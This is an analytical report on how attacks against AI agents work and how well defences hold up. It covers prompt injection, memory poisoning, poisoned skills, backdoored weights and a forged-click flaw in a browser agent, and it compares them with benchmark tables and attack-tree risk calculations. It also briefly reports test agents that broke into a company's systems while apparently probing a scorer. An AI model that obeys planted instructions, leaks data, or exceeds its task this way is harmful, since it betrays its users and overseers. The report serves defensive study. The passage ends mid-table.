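The tasks for each entry involve different mixtures of harm, so the table doesn't establish that poisoned skills are several times as dangerous as hidden instructions. It also can't show which route most often leaks a file, because the scores are broken down only by entry. The memory tasks differ from the payroll case because they plant a rule that links an ordinary-sounding phrase to a harmful action, while the payroll attack plants a false fact.

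Some of the rates are uncertain. All the published skill percentages are multiples of 1/51, so they seem to come from 51 of the 110 tasks. In four repeated runs with two of the models, the standard deviation of the unsafe-outcome rate ranged from about 2 to 10 points, depending on the setting, so the gap between 41% and 42% is meaningless. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, also the top-scoring model. The researchers chose it because its judgements were the most stable and closest to human judgements in a small internal trial, but it may still have favoured its own behaviour.

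### How practical each route is

The rates also don't measure how hard it is for an attacker to set up each attack. The memory and skill tests begin after someone has contaminated the memory or supplied the skill. The direct and indirect tests assume less preparation, since the attacker only needs access to the agent or a way to email it. A route with a 9% success rate that any stranger can try many times may be a bigger practical problem than one with a 62% rate that requires the victim to install something.

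*AgentCanary* includes one test with 77 attacks that run over several sessions. The attacker first gets the agent to save a false memory or install a poisoned skill, and a later request that looks harmless then triggers the memory or skill. On average, 51% of these attacks ended in unsafe outcomes. But the attacker gave the first instructions as a user of the agent, a more privileged position than that of someone who can only send it mail.

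#### MINJA and its retest

An attacker can plant misleading records in an agent's memory without direct access to it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced an attack called MINJA, which targets agents that save past questions and answers and retrieve similar ones as examples for new questions. If several people share the agent, an ordinary user can ask questions that lead it to produce and save misleading records. When another user later asks something similar, the agent may retrieve those records and repeat their mistake.

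According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), MINJA's inventors claimed to inject their records in over 95% of cases and to achieve the attack's final aim in over 70% on most datasets. Sunil and colleagues suspected that these results depended on a nearly empty memory, and tested this with an agent that answers questions about hospital records. They tried to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asked about another. They used 50 wordings of the false claim meant to cause this swap, and varied how many legitimate records were in memory and how many the agent retrieved for each question.

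| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate records in memory stopped most attacks when the agent retrieved three records, even though only two of the six were about the patient in question. With GPT-4o-mini, one reason was that the agent often didn't retrieve the false records, and the rate of successful injection fell from 100% to 27%. The false records also had less influence when the agent did retrieve them. Only about a quarter of successful injections led to a wrong answer (6.7% of all attempts), compared with 62% when the memory was empty. The Llama model accepted almost every injection but never acted on one, apparently because it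 followed the correct examples instead.

Retrieving more records made the attack easier again by bringing in less similar ones, including false ones. Doubling the number of attack questions from two to four had no significant effect on its own. (The last two rows of the table used four.)

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be harder still against a real hospital system, which may hold millions of records. Their test shows that we can't assume the original success rates are typical, but it used only one pair of patients, two fairly weak models and an agent that compared questions by spelling rather than meaning. The size of the memory may also matter less than how many correct records it holds on the attacker's chosen subject. A mail assistant might have thousands of memories but only one entry for the payroll office's address. If that entry is false, the assistant has no correct one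 to retrieve instead, which is closer to the empty memory in the first row.

### Four reports from July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four reports and concludes that they reveal the same flaw. That is fair if it means that an agent with broad permissions can do harm whichever part of the system goes wrong. But the failures don't all happen in the same way, and one of the four reports isn't about an attack.

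#### A forged click

Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, by faking a mouse click. The problem goes back to ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw discovered by the security firm LayerX. LayerX showed that Claude for Chrome trusted any script running on Claude's website, including scripts injected by other extensions. These scripts could give Claude any prompt.

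Anthropic then restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that this fix limited the requests a caller could make without restricting who could make them. The software still didn't check whether a person or a script had clicked the button that starts a task.

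The forged click loads a prompt that Anthropic wrote, so the attack doesn't depend on a model confusing data with instructions, and it works whether the user has selected Opus, Sonnet or Fable. Manifold classes it as indirect prompt injection, but the label fits poorly. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would not help. Checking that clicks are genuine would help, and Manifold says this takes one line of code.

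Like the attacks on the mail assistant, the forged click is a confused deputy problem, in which Claude uses the owner's access to Gmail on behalf of another program. By default, the owner must still approve the task before Claude reads anything, but in an optional mode Claude runs it silently, without asking. Manifold therefore rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the optional one. Manifold reported the problem in May, and The Hacker News found the check still missing when it unpacked the then-current version in July.

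#### An email that plants a memory

In the second report, researchers connected an agent to an inbox and sent it emails from their own account. According to The Next Web, the emails passed the spam filter, and in more than half of cases the agent saved their instructions in its long-term memory without telling the user. Here the agent does treat outside text as instructions. The attack combines two vectors, because an indirect prompt injection contaminates the memory, which then affects later sessions.

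The planting rate alone overstates the danger, because the agent must also act on the false rule. If an email planted a false rule half the time, and the agent acted on such rules as often as the average model in *AgentCanary* (42%), the attack would succeed about 21% of the time. The two figures come from different systems, so this is only an illustration.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, 2026) describes a memory attack called GhostWriter and a defence that sets a policy on what the agent may save and screens what it retrieves. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, 2026) also argues that persistent memory changes the threat from prompt injection, and that defences should protect memory updates without blocking useful ones.

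#### A poisoned model

Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security firm Semgrep poisoned an open-weight model with ten training examples, in about an hour and for less than £75. The model then wrote code with a hidden security hole, even in response to prompts it had never seen, and larger models were easier to poison. The failure in this case lies in the model itself, because the poisoning changed its weights, although The Next Web says that in all four cases the model behaves properly and the failure lies in its surroundings.

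David Kaplan, of the security firm Origin, built a model that steals data through an email tool without alerting the user. The malicious behaviour is in the weights, so an agent running on this model could leak the salary file even if every email, memory entry and tool description were clean.

#### Changing connectors

The fourth report, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, surveys connectors, the links through which ChatGPT and Claude use services such as Gmail and Slack. PromptArmor tracked them for six weeks and recorded new tools, wider permissions and new instructions to the model. The nine-minute figure is an average across all the connectors and implies roughly 6,700 changes, but The Next Web reports that only 931 of the 2,517 connectors changed. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, four of which can destroy data.

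Vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions during the six weeks, and each rewrite changed text that helps a model decide when to act. A customer who reviewed the descriptions only at installation would have missed all of these changes. This shows how an opening for tool-description poisoning could appear after a company has approved a tool, though it doesn't show that anyone attacked a connector.

The Next Web explains the danger of connectors using software developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta", which means the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The mail assistant's job gives it all three. The idea describes indirect prompt injection well but fits some other routes less neatly. With a poisoned memory, the exposure may have happened weeks before the leak. Kaplan's model needs only private data and a way to send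 it, without any untrusted content.

### Failures without an attacker

An assistant can confuse the two Martins without an attacker's involvement. If one is the finance director and the other an outside supplier, an assistant that guesses which one the colleague meant instead of asking may make the same tool call an attacker would have wanted.

*AgentCanary* tests such cases with its 55 intrinsic-failure tasks. Each combines an ordinary request with a situation in which the obvious shortcut is unsafe. The target may be ambiguous, a long document may contain something private, stored information may be out of date, or the user may want something deleted quickly. A safe agent would look more closely, limit what it does or ask the user. The average rate of unsafe outcomes was 41%, and nine of the twelve models failed in more than a third of the tasks.

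The 41% rate is about the same as the rate for contaminated memory. Agents wouldn't necessarily make such mistakes as often in their normal work, because the researchers designed every task to contain a trap. But a filter for malicious text would miss this whole class of failures, since the tasks contain no such text. The better models also did worse here than in the indirect attacks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never followed a hidden instruction, but they had unsafe outcomes in 30.9% and 20.0% of the tasks without an attacker.

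An agent can also exceed its authority while pursuing a goal its developer gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its August 2026 report that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

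## How much risk remains when one route is closed?

Even if the company trained its mail assistant to ignore every instruction in an email, the other routes to a leak would stay open. The remaining risk depends on how likely those routes are to succeed and whether an attacker would switch to them. Engineers can estimate this risk with attack trees and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes.

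### Attack trees and fault trees

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so an OR joins them. To overhear the combination, the thief must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so an AND joins those two steps because both are necessary. Schneier helped popularise the method, but *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) traces it to earlier "threat logic trees" proposed by Weiss.

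A fault tree uses the same two connections but covers failures of any kind, including broken parts and human mistakes. The method began in American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. The US nuclear regulator published a standard guide, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which NASA updated as *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) surveys ways of combining the two kinds of tree. A combined tree suits the mail assistant because only three of its four routes need an attacker.

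At the top of this tree is the failure: the salary file reaches an outsider. An OR joins four branches below it:

- a hidden instruction reaches the inbox AND the model follows it
- someone plants a false payroll address in memory AND a colleague later asks the assistant to send the salaries to payroll
- someone installs a malicious mail plugin AND the assistant uses it to send the file
- the assistant confuses the two Martins when it sends the file

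A minimal cut set is a set of events that causes the failure, but wouldn't if any one of them were missing. Each of the four branches is a minimal cut set, and the last contains only one event. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) calls the equivalent in an attack tree a minimal attack. In its example, a thief can get a PIN by stealing a notebook, or by intercepting transactions and breaking their weak encryption. A thief who did all three would also succeed, but that attack isn't minimal because it includes unnecessary steps.

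Preventing one event disables every cut set that contains it and leaves the others intact. To rule out the failure, the company has to prevent at least one event in every minimal cut set. In this tree, that takes four measures, because no event appears in more than one branch.

A shared step changes this. Suppose the assistant can send a file only after a person has confirmed the recipient. The file then leaks if one of the routes gets that far AND the person approves the wrong recipient. If A and B are two of the routes and C is the person's mistake, then

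(A OR B) AND C = (A AND C) OR (B AND C)

The person's mistake (C) is now part of both cut sets, so preventing it would block both routes. It would not block a plugin that bypasses the confirmation, because that route's cut set doesn't contain C.

### Chances of success

The probabilities and prices for the mail assistant in the following examples are illustrative, not measurements. Let a hidden instruction succeed with probability 0.30, a false memory entry with probability 0.10 and a malicious plugin with probability 0.05. Each number covers a whole branch, including the planting. If the three outcomes are independent, all of the attacks fail with probability

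0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.5985

An attacker who tries each vector once succeeds 40.2% of the time. With the email vector closed, the chance that both remaining attacks fail is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the attacker succeeds 14.5% of the time. Closing that vector removes nearly two thirds of the risk from this attacker.

Adding the three original probabilities would give 45%, which is too high because it double-counts cases where two attacks succeed and triple-counts cases where all three do. Stamatelatos and colleagues accept addition as a good approximation when the probabilities are below about 0.1, as they usually are for machine parts. Attack success rates are often much higher, so the full calculation matters more here.

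An attacker who can make only one attempt will choose the best open vector. Closing the email vector cuts this attacker's chance of success from 30% to 10%. A persistent attacker can keep trying the 10% vector. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so at least one succeeds 65.1% of the time, more than twice the single-attempt attacker's original 30%. If the email vector had stayed open, at least one of ten independent attempts would have succeeded 97.2% of the time. Closing it therefore still helps against a persistent attacker, but much less than it helps against an attacker with one attempt.

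Now suppose the company leaves all three vectors open and adds a shared step that stops 90% of the attacks arriving through each. The probabilities fall to 0.03, 0.01 and 0.005, and an attacker who tries each vector once succeeds about 4.5% of the time.

| Defence (all figures illustrative) | One attempt at each open vector | Best single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 30% |
| Email vector closed | 14.5% | 10% |
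| Memory vector closed | 33.5% | 30% |
| Plugin vector closed | 37.0% | 30% |
| Shared step stops 90% through every vector | 4.5% | 3% |
| The same, but the plugin bypasses the shared step | 8.8% | 5% |

The middle rows use a standard measure that Stamatelatos and colleagues call risk reduction worth, which is based on how far the result at the top of the tree falls when one event's probability is set to zero. Closing the plugin vector first would reduce the risk only slightly. But once the company has added the shared step, a plugin that bypasses it becomes the attacker's best option and nearly doubles the remaining risk.

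An attacker can also exploit the shared step by trying repeatedly. If each attempt through email has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 26.3%. A check that stops 90% of attacks therefore needs a second safeguard, such as a limit on attempts or an alarm after the first few.

### The price of the cheapest route

Many attackers care about cost as much as the probability of success. In Schneier's scheme, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, because the attacker can choose which branch to use. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, because the attacker has to pay for all of them.

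His safe shows the consequence. Among the attacks that need no special equipment, the cheapest is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. The owner pays this person more, which raises the necessary bribe to $80,000. But the price of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because at that point another attack is cheaper, presumably hiring thugs to threaten someone. The last $20,000 of resistance to bribery achieves nothing. (Schneier's figures are illustrative too.)

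Suppose that attacking the mail assistant costs $200 with a hidden instruction in an email, $1,000 with a false memory entry and $5,000 with a malicious plugin. Closing the email vector raises the cost of the cheapest attack from $200 to $1,000, however much the company spent on closing it. Closing the memory vector as well raises it to $5,000, but closing only the memory vector leaves it at $200. If all three attacks also had to get past a shared step, at a cost of $3,000, the cheapest would cost $3,200 with every vector open.

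Whether the first increase matters depends on what the file is worth to the attacker. A price of $1,000 would deter someone who expects to make $800 from it but would hardly affect someone who expects to make $50,000.

The price of an attack also depends on the attacker. Schneier points out that attackers vary in skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. A stranger might have to spend $5,000 to get a malicious plugin into the company. The developer who already maintains the mail plugin can add the malicious code for almost nothing, and closing the email vector does not affect that developer. The company would need to price the same tree separately for each kind of attacker it fears.

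### When failures coincide

The calculations so far assumed independence, which matters most when a company puts several defences in a row. Let two email filters each miss 10% of attacks. An attack gets through only if both miss it, and the probability of that is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks when tested separately. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second filter misses half of the attacks that get past the first, 5% get past both. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second filter adds no protection. Separate tests can't distinguish these cases, so testers have to run both filters on the same attacks and count how many both miss.

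Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with three hypothetical backup machine parts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing defect, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high. They recommend accounting for common causes wherever a design relies on identical active parts. There is similar reason to suspect a common cause of failure in two filters built on the same language model or trained on the same collection of known attacks.

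Dependence between attacks matters less in the three-vector example than it does for repeated attempts. The original 40.2% could be as low as 30% if the attacks tend to succeed on the same occasions, or as high as 45% if they never succeed together. After the company closes the email vector, the range is only 10% to 15%. With ten repeated attempts, if a single hidden weakness decides whether they all work, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 10% instead of rising to 65.1%. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than 65.1%.

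The calculation is also more complicated when several branches need the same step. Suppose two branches need the assistant to have access to the salary folder, which it has with probability 0.5, and everything else in both branches always works. The file then leaks with probability 0.5, but a program that works up the tree one branch at a time would treat the branches as independent and calculate 0.75. Budde and Stoelinga therefore use a different method for trees with shared parts, and prove that finding a minimal attack in such trees can require a lot of computation.

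### What the trees leave out

Attackers adapt to defences, unlike the parts in a fault tree, which fail regardless of which other parts engineers have improved. Suppose an attacker with three attempts had planned to use each vector once. When the email vector closes, the attacker can spend all three attempts on the memory vector and succeed 27.1% of the time, not 14.5%. The attacker may also find a new technique that gets past the filter, which would mean that the email vector's probability was never zero. A defence can also add a new branch to the tree, for example if the email filter is itself a language model that follows hidden instructions.

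Reliable probabilities are scarce as well. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank sources of data on machine parts, preferring records of the same component on real missions and putting standard handbooks last. Attacks on AI systems rarely have comparable records. A published attack success rate may also cover only part of a branch. For example, *AgentCanary*'s rate for contaminated memory excludes the step of planting the contamination.

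The hardest omission to correct is a route that nobody has thought of, because leaving out a branch has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a probability of zero. If the illustrative tree had a fourth vector with a success probability of 0.20, the attacker's chance of success would be 52.1% before the company closed the email vector and 31.6% afterwards. The company, unaware of the fourth vector, would calculate a fall from 40.2% to 14.5%. It would underestimate the remaining risk by more than half and think it had removed 64% of the original risk when it had removed 39%.

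Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary, though he concedes that an attack may still be missing. Stamatelatos and colleagues call probabilities of one in a billion or less "fictitious" and take them as a sign that the tree lacks more likely causes. Their handbook also advises engineers not to model unforeseen actions by human operators, because the list would be almost endless. Listing the possible actions of an AI agent that can choose its own steps is difficult for much the same reason.

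These gaps make the tree more useful for comparing defences than for estimating total risk. If closing the plugin vector barely changes the result under any plausible set of numbers, the company has good reason to close another vector first, even though it doesn't know the true probability of a leak.

### When closing one route is still worthwhile

Closing one route can remove most of the risk if that route is much more likely to succeed than the others. If the illustrative probabilities were instead 0.30, 0.01 and 0.005, closing the first vector would cut the attacker's chance of success from 31.0% to 1.5%. Such lopsided trees are common in engineering. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the probability of failure. The pattern may be less stable under attack, because attackers have a reason to work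 on routes that defenders have neglected.

Closing one route also helps when the likely attackers cannot switch to another. A stranger who knows only the assistant's email address may have no way to install a plugin. Closing the email route may also close some of this attacker's other routes, because an email can be used to plant a false memory. If the assistant stops obeying instructions in emails, it should also stop saving false rules when an email tells it to, although it could still save a false address that looks like ordinary information.

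A single attack tree can understate the benefit of closing a vector, because the tree covers only one failure and closing the vector may prevent others too. An attack can also do harm without reaching its final goal, so *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) assigns damage to intermediate steps as well as to the goal itself.

The check for genuine clicks that Manifold proposed for Claude for Chrome takes only one line, so it would be worth adding even if it removed only a small part of the total risk.

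The remaining risk is easiest to estimate for accidents, because they do not adapt when a route is closed. If the assistant asks which Martin a colleague means whenever the name is ambiguous, the leaks this prevents will not reappear through its memory or its plugins. The risk should fall by the calculated amount, provided the original estimate was sound and people don't start answering the question without reading it.

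## How do defences built for one route fare against others?

Closing one vector may change an attacker's chances through the others, although the calculations for the mail assistant assumed it would not. A filter for hidden instructions in emails might also catch some false memory entries, or training against such emails might make the assistant more trusting of whatever is already in its memory. Experiments can test this by measuring the same defence against attacks that share an aim but use different routes. Researchers have found that some defences built for one route partly protect another, while others do almost nothing for it. There is less evidence that a defence can make another route easier to attack.

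### Hidden instructions and false memories

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Their agent read replies on the social network X, and when one reply asked for money, the agent sent a small sum to the stranger who wrote it. The researchers stopped this attack by putting markers around all text from outside and telling the model to treat it as data. But ElizaOS keeps one memory for all its users and platforms, so they could plant a false record in it through the chat service Discord. When a user on X later asked for an ordinary transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. Defences in the prompt stopped only the first attack, although both had the same outcome.

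To measure the difference, Patlan and colleagues built the benchmark CrAIBench. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks that try to change a recipient, a token or a vote. They ran the attacks with the same core text once through a tool's output (indirect prompt injection) and once through the agent's memory. They also tried three system prompts, all of which used markers around retrieved text. The basic prompt had no other defence, the second added a long warning about risky instructions, and the third told the agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction.

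The table pools the attack success rates from the benchmark's three groups of tasks.

| Model | Hidden instructions, basic prompt | Hidden instructions, with warning | Hidden instructions, with confirmation | False memories, basic prompt | False memories, with warning | False memories, with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 58% | 18% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 29% | 5% | 95% | 77% | 48% |
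| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% | 13% | 78% | 64% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 75% | 51% | 40% |
| Average | 53% | 25% | 9% | 85% | 71% | 49% |

On average, the warning halved the success rate of hidden instructions but cut that of false memories by only a sixth. The warning mentioned the agent's memory, so the gap can't be due to leaving it out. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the newest of the four models, resisted nearly all hidden instructions even with the basic prompt, yet it followed three quarters of the false memories, a weakness that a developer testing only with hidden instructions would have missed.

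The confirmation prompt seems to protect against attacks through both routes, but it also stopped much of the agents' legitimate work. With no attack, the four models together completed 87% of the tasks with the basic prompt and 35% with the confirmation prompt. Some attacks therefore probably failed only because the agent had stopped to ask a question. GPT-4o completed 25 of the 135 ordinary tasks with the confirmation prompt but still carried out 48% of the attacks through memory, perhaps partly because some planted entries claimed the action already had approval.

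The wording of the planted entries also affected how often the attacks succeeded. With the confirmation prompt, blunt entries in the basic blockchain tasks succeeded 18% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Patlan and colleagues used their most manipulative entries in a group of tasks that included votes, where the range was 60% to 89%.

The comparison between the two routes isn't perfectly even. The hidden instructions came in a wrapper that named the user and the model, the most successful style in an earlier benchmark. That should have helped them, though a newer model might have learned to recognise such an obvious style. The false memories had only a neutral heading, but they had a better position. In a published transcript, the memory entry arrives as the same type of message as the user's request, while hidden instructions arrive in tool output. The gap may partly reflect this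 position. As in *AgentCanary*, the memory tests began with the false entry already in place.

#### Fine-tuning against false memories

Fine-tuning worked much better than any of the defences in the prompt. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on 2,199 blockchain requests, extended with examples of memory attacks, and on 3,000 harmless ones. They then tested it on 31 simpler tasks with 121 attacks through memory. The number of successful attacks fell from 103 (85.1%) to two (1.7%). The model did what the user wanted in 85.1% of attacked tasks, up from 44.6%, and its performance without an attack didn't suffer. Defences in the prompt stopped only about 30% of the attacks on the same tasks.

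This is good evidence that training can stop attacks through memory, at least on simple tasks and when the attacks resemble those in the training data. The researchers didn't test the fine-tuned model against hidden instructions in tool output, so the result doesn't show whether the defence also works against that route.

#### The same pattern in a web browser

In a smaller test, Patlan and colleagues tried to make Browser-Use, an agent that operates websites, send a user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site. Without defences, attacks through web content and through memory each succeeded more than 80% of the time. Warnings and markers stopped most of the attacks through web content, even when the attacker could insert text every time the agent retrieved a page, but a single false entry in the conversation history still worked in a substantial share of cases. The test used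 only nine tasks, but it suggests that this gap between the two routes isn't limited to cryptocurrency.

### Three handcrafted defences against four vectors

CrAIBench compares two attack routes. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four, using tasks from *AgentCanary* and other harmful user requests. They tested runtime defences, which add protections around a model while it runs, without changing its weights. SecureClaw filters what the model reads, ClawKeeper restricts what it can do, and OpenClaw Shield does some of both, all using rules written by people. None targets a single vector, but each intervenes at particular points in the agent's work, so its protection may still depend on the route.

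The researchers also tested their own system, HARD, in which language models write and revise the rules. Every test used the same agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Contaminated memory | Poisoned skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 20.5% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| SecureClaw | 66.3% | 19.2% | 57.3% | 46.9% |
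| ClawKeeper | 63.9% | 24.4% | 53.9% | 54.3% |
| OpenClaw Shield | 36.1% | 19.2% | 36.5% | 39.5% |
| HARD, evolved separately for each column | 12.1% | 1.3% | 13.9% | 7.4% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives different ones for several cells. In the text, Shield's rates are 41.0% for direct injection, 12.8% for indirect injection and 41.8% for contaminated memory, and HARD's four rates are 15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%. The discrepancy may come from the number of runs. The text describes averages of four runs, and its figures are consistent with that. Most of the table's figures match a whole number of tasks in one run (66.3% is 55 of 83, for example), and an appendix also mentions a single pass.

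The main pattern holds whichever set is right. SecureClaw left direct injection at its undefended rate of about 66% in both sets, while the rate for poisoned skills was 13.6 points lower than with no defence. A filter meant to catch suspicious outside content may let a request from the user through. Shield cut three of the four rates by a third to a half. Its effect on indirect injection is unclear, because the table shows almost no change but the text suggests a larger one.

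Smaller differences mean little, because the standard deviation between runs was as high as 5.7 points, according to Ruan and colleagues. ClawKeeper's rate for indirect injection is 3.9 points above the undefended rate, but that is only three more tasks out of 78, so it isn't good evidence that ClawKeeper did harm.

#### What the HARD results show

HARD starts with an unprotected agent and lets it fail. For each successful attack, a language model decides whether the best repair is a policy (a written principle that the agent reads) or a gate (a pattern that blocks matching tool calls). Further language model calls write the repair, and the cycle repeats. The researchers used about half of the tasks to develop the repairs and kept the rest for testing.

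HARD's rates are by far the lowest in the table, but they belong to four different defences, because the researchers ran the process separately for each vector. The rates show that one method can produce a good defence for each vector when it has examples of attacks through that vector. They don't establish whether the rules learned from poisoned skills would stop a false memory, or whether an agent could use all four sets of rules at once without conflicts.

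HARD also had an advantage over its rivals because it learned from other tasks in the benchmark used to test it. Three of the paper's five authors had helped create that benchmark. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since the test tasks were new to HARD, but an independent test on other tasks would be more convincing.

Which of the two kinds of repair worked better depended on the attack vector. With policies alone, the attack success rate was 16.9% for direct injection, 1.3% for indirect injection and 12.3% for poisoned skills. With gates alone, the rates were 53.0%, 19.2% and 45.7%. Against contaminated memory, gates did slightly better, with a rate of 30.8% compared with 32.7% for policies, and using both lowered it to 13.9%. A developer who tested only one vector could easily choose the worse repair for another.

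### New techniques within one vector

A defence can also fail to carry over between techniques that use the same vector. Ruan and colleagues tested HARD against direct attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages, each of which looks reasonable by itself. Over five rounds, the gates-only version built up 97 rules. The attack success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the attacks it had learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on new attacks of the same kind.

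The version that used only policies did much better on the new attacks, which succeeded against it 4.8% of the time. The rate for the combined version was 12.1%. In one case, the attacker disguised a forbidden command by building it up over several messages. None of the combined version's 18 gate rules recognised the result, and its policies didn't prevent it either. The version with only policies had learned a principle about disguised commands and refused. The researchers think the gates in the combined version had dealt with many of the easier failures, leaving its policies with less to learn from. This would explain why it did worse than policies alone.

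*Membrane* (Ruan et al., 2026) describes a system that stores each harmful interaction with a similar harmless one and files the pair under the attack's strategy. When a new request arrives, the system looks up related pairs to help decide whether the request is safe. Organising the pairs by strategy could help it recognise a familiar attack in new wording, and the harmless examples could keep it from refusing too many safe requests. But the system guards individual queries, so success against an unfamiliar strategy would mainly show transfer between techniques. It would not show that the system could catch a poisoned plugin, whose code never appears in a query.

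Adaptive attackers, who revise an attack according to how the system responds, also defeat defences within the route they were built for.

### Chat filters inside an agent

Some defences were built for ordinary chatbots, where the main concern is a user who asks for something harmful. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these defences work when the harmful text is in an agent's working environment. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, and 56 attacks with aims such as stealing keys or adding an administrator account. The attacker's text can be in a file, a file name, a settings file, an archive or the output of a program. These are all forms of indirect injection, so the benchmark varies where the text appears but covers only one attack vector.

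The researchers recorded 41,824 attack runs with 19 models, 26,220 of them without a defence. The undefended attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with model averages ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but many of its runs ended early because they reached a spending limit, so the figure isn't a sign of good resistance.

Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on a subset of 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because agents were especially vulnerable there. Across five models, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded with no defence. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two classifiers made to detect unsafe chat content, reduced this only to 44.0% and 43.8%. Their protection transferred partially, stopping about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

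The classifiers may have missed so many attacks partly because of what the attacks were meant to do. One is meant to make the agent lower a version number in a project file, and another to make it switch off a check that runs before code is saved. Text asking for either can read like ordinary technical advice. A classifier that looks for content about weapons or violence would be unlikely to flag it, because the harm depends on who wrote the text and what the user wanted. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings and text format they tested.

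Defences aimed at injection did better. Labelling each piece of retrieved text with its source brought the average attack success rate down to 25.7%, and adding explicit instructions to ignore injected commands brought it down to 14.3%. Paraphrasing the retrieved text was much less effective, at 41.9%, and it raised the attack success rate by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The added instructions also raised task completion under attack by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

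Added instructions sharply reduced indirect injection attacks in INFUSE, but CrAIBench's added warning barely reduced attacks through memory. The two benchmarks use different models, tasks and wordings, so their rates can't be compared directly. Still, the INFUSE result gives a company no reason to expect a similar reduction in attacks that use false memories.

#### Uncertainty in the INFUSE rates

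A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, and it seems to have missed many that did. In a sample that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they thought the agent had complied. The true success rates may therefore be higher. The defences would still rank in the same order if the model missed a similar share of successful attacks for each one, which is plausible but not certain.

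Whether an attack works also depends on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had worked in their test framework and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model, task and attack. The attack worked again in 102 cases, or 22.4%. Some of the drop would probably have occurred without a change of framework, because the researchers chose only cases in which the attack had already succeeded, and agents don't behave identically every time. Even so, a defence that looks sufficient in one framework needs to be tested again in another.

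### Defences built for memory

The experiments so far mostly test whether defences against injection protect memory. The reverse question is whether defences built for memory help against other routes. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful set of defences for this comparison, but tests them only against attacks on memory.

In one attack, an outsider uses an email to plant a hidden instruction in a mail assistant's long-term memory. When the user later mentions something sensitive, such as income or an illness, the assistant sends that message to the outsider. The researchers used an automated search to improve the emails for each kind of memory and each defence, then tested the best ones on new conversations.

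The table gives the success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. The assistant used one of four kinds of memory: a list of saved facts, facts that a separate program extracts from conversations, a searchable log of past conversations, or the most recent history.

| Defence | Saved list | Extracted facts | Searchable log | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
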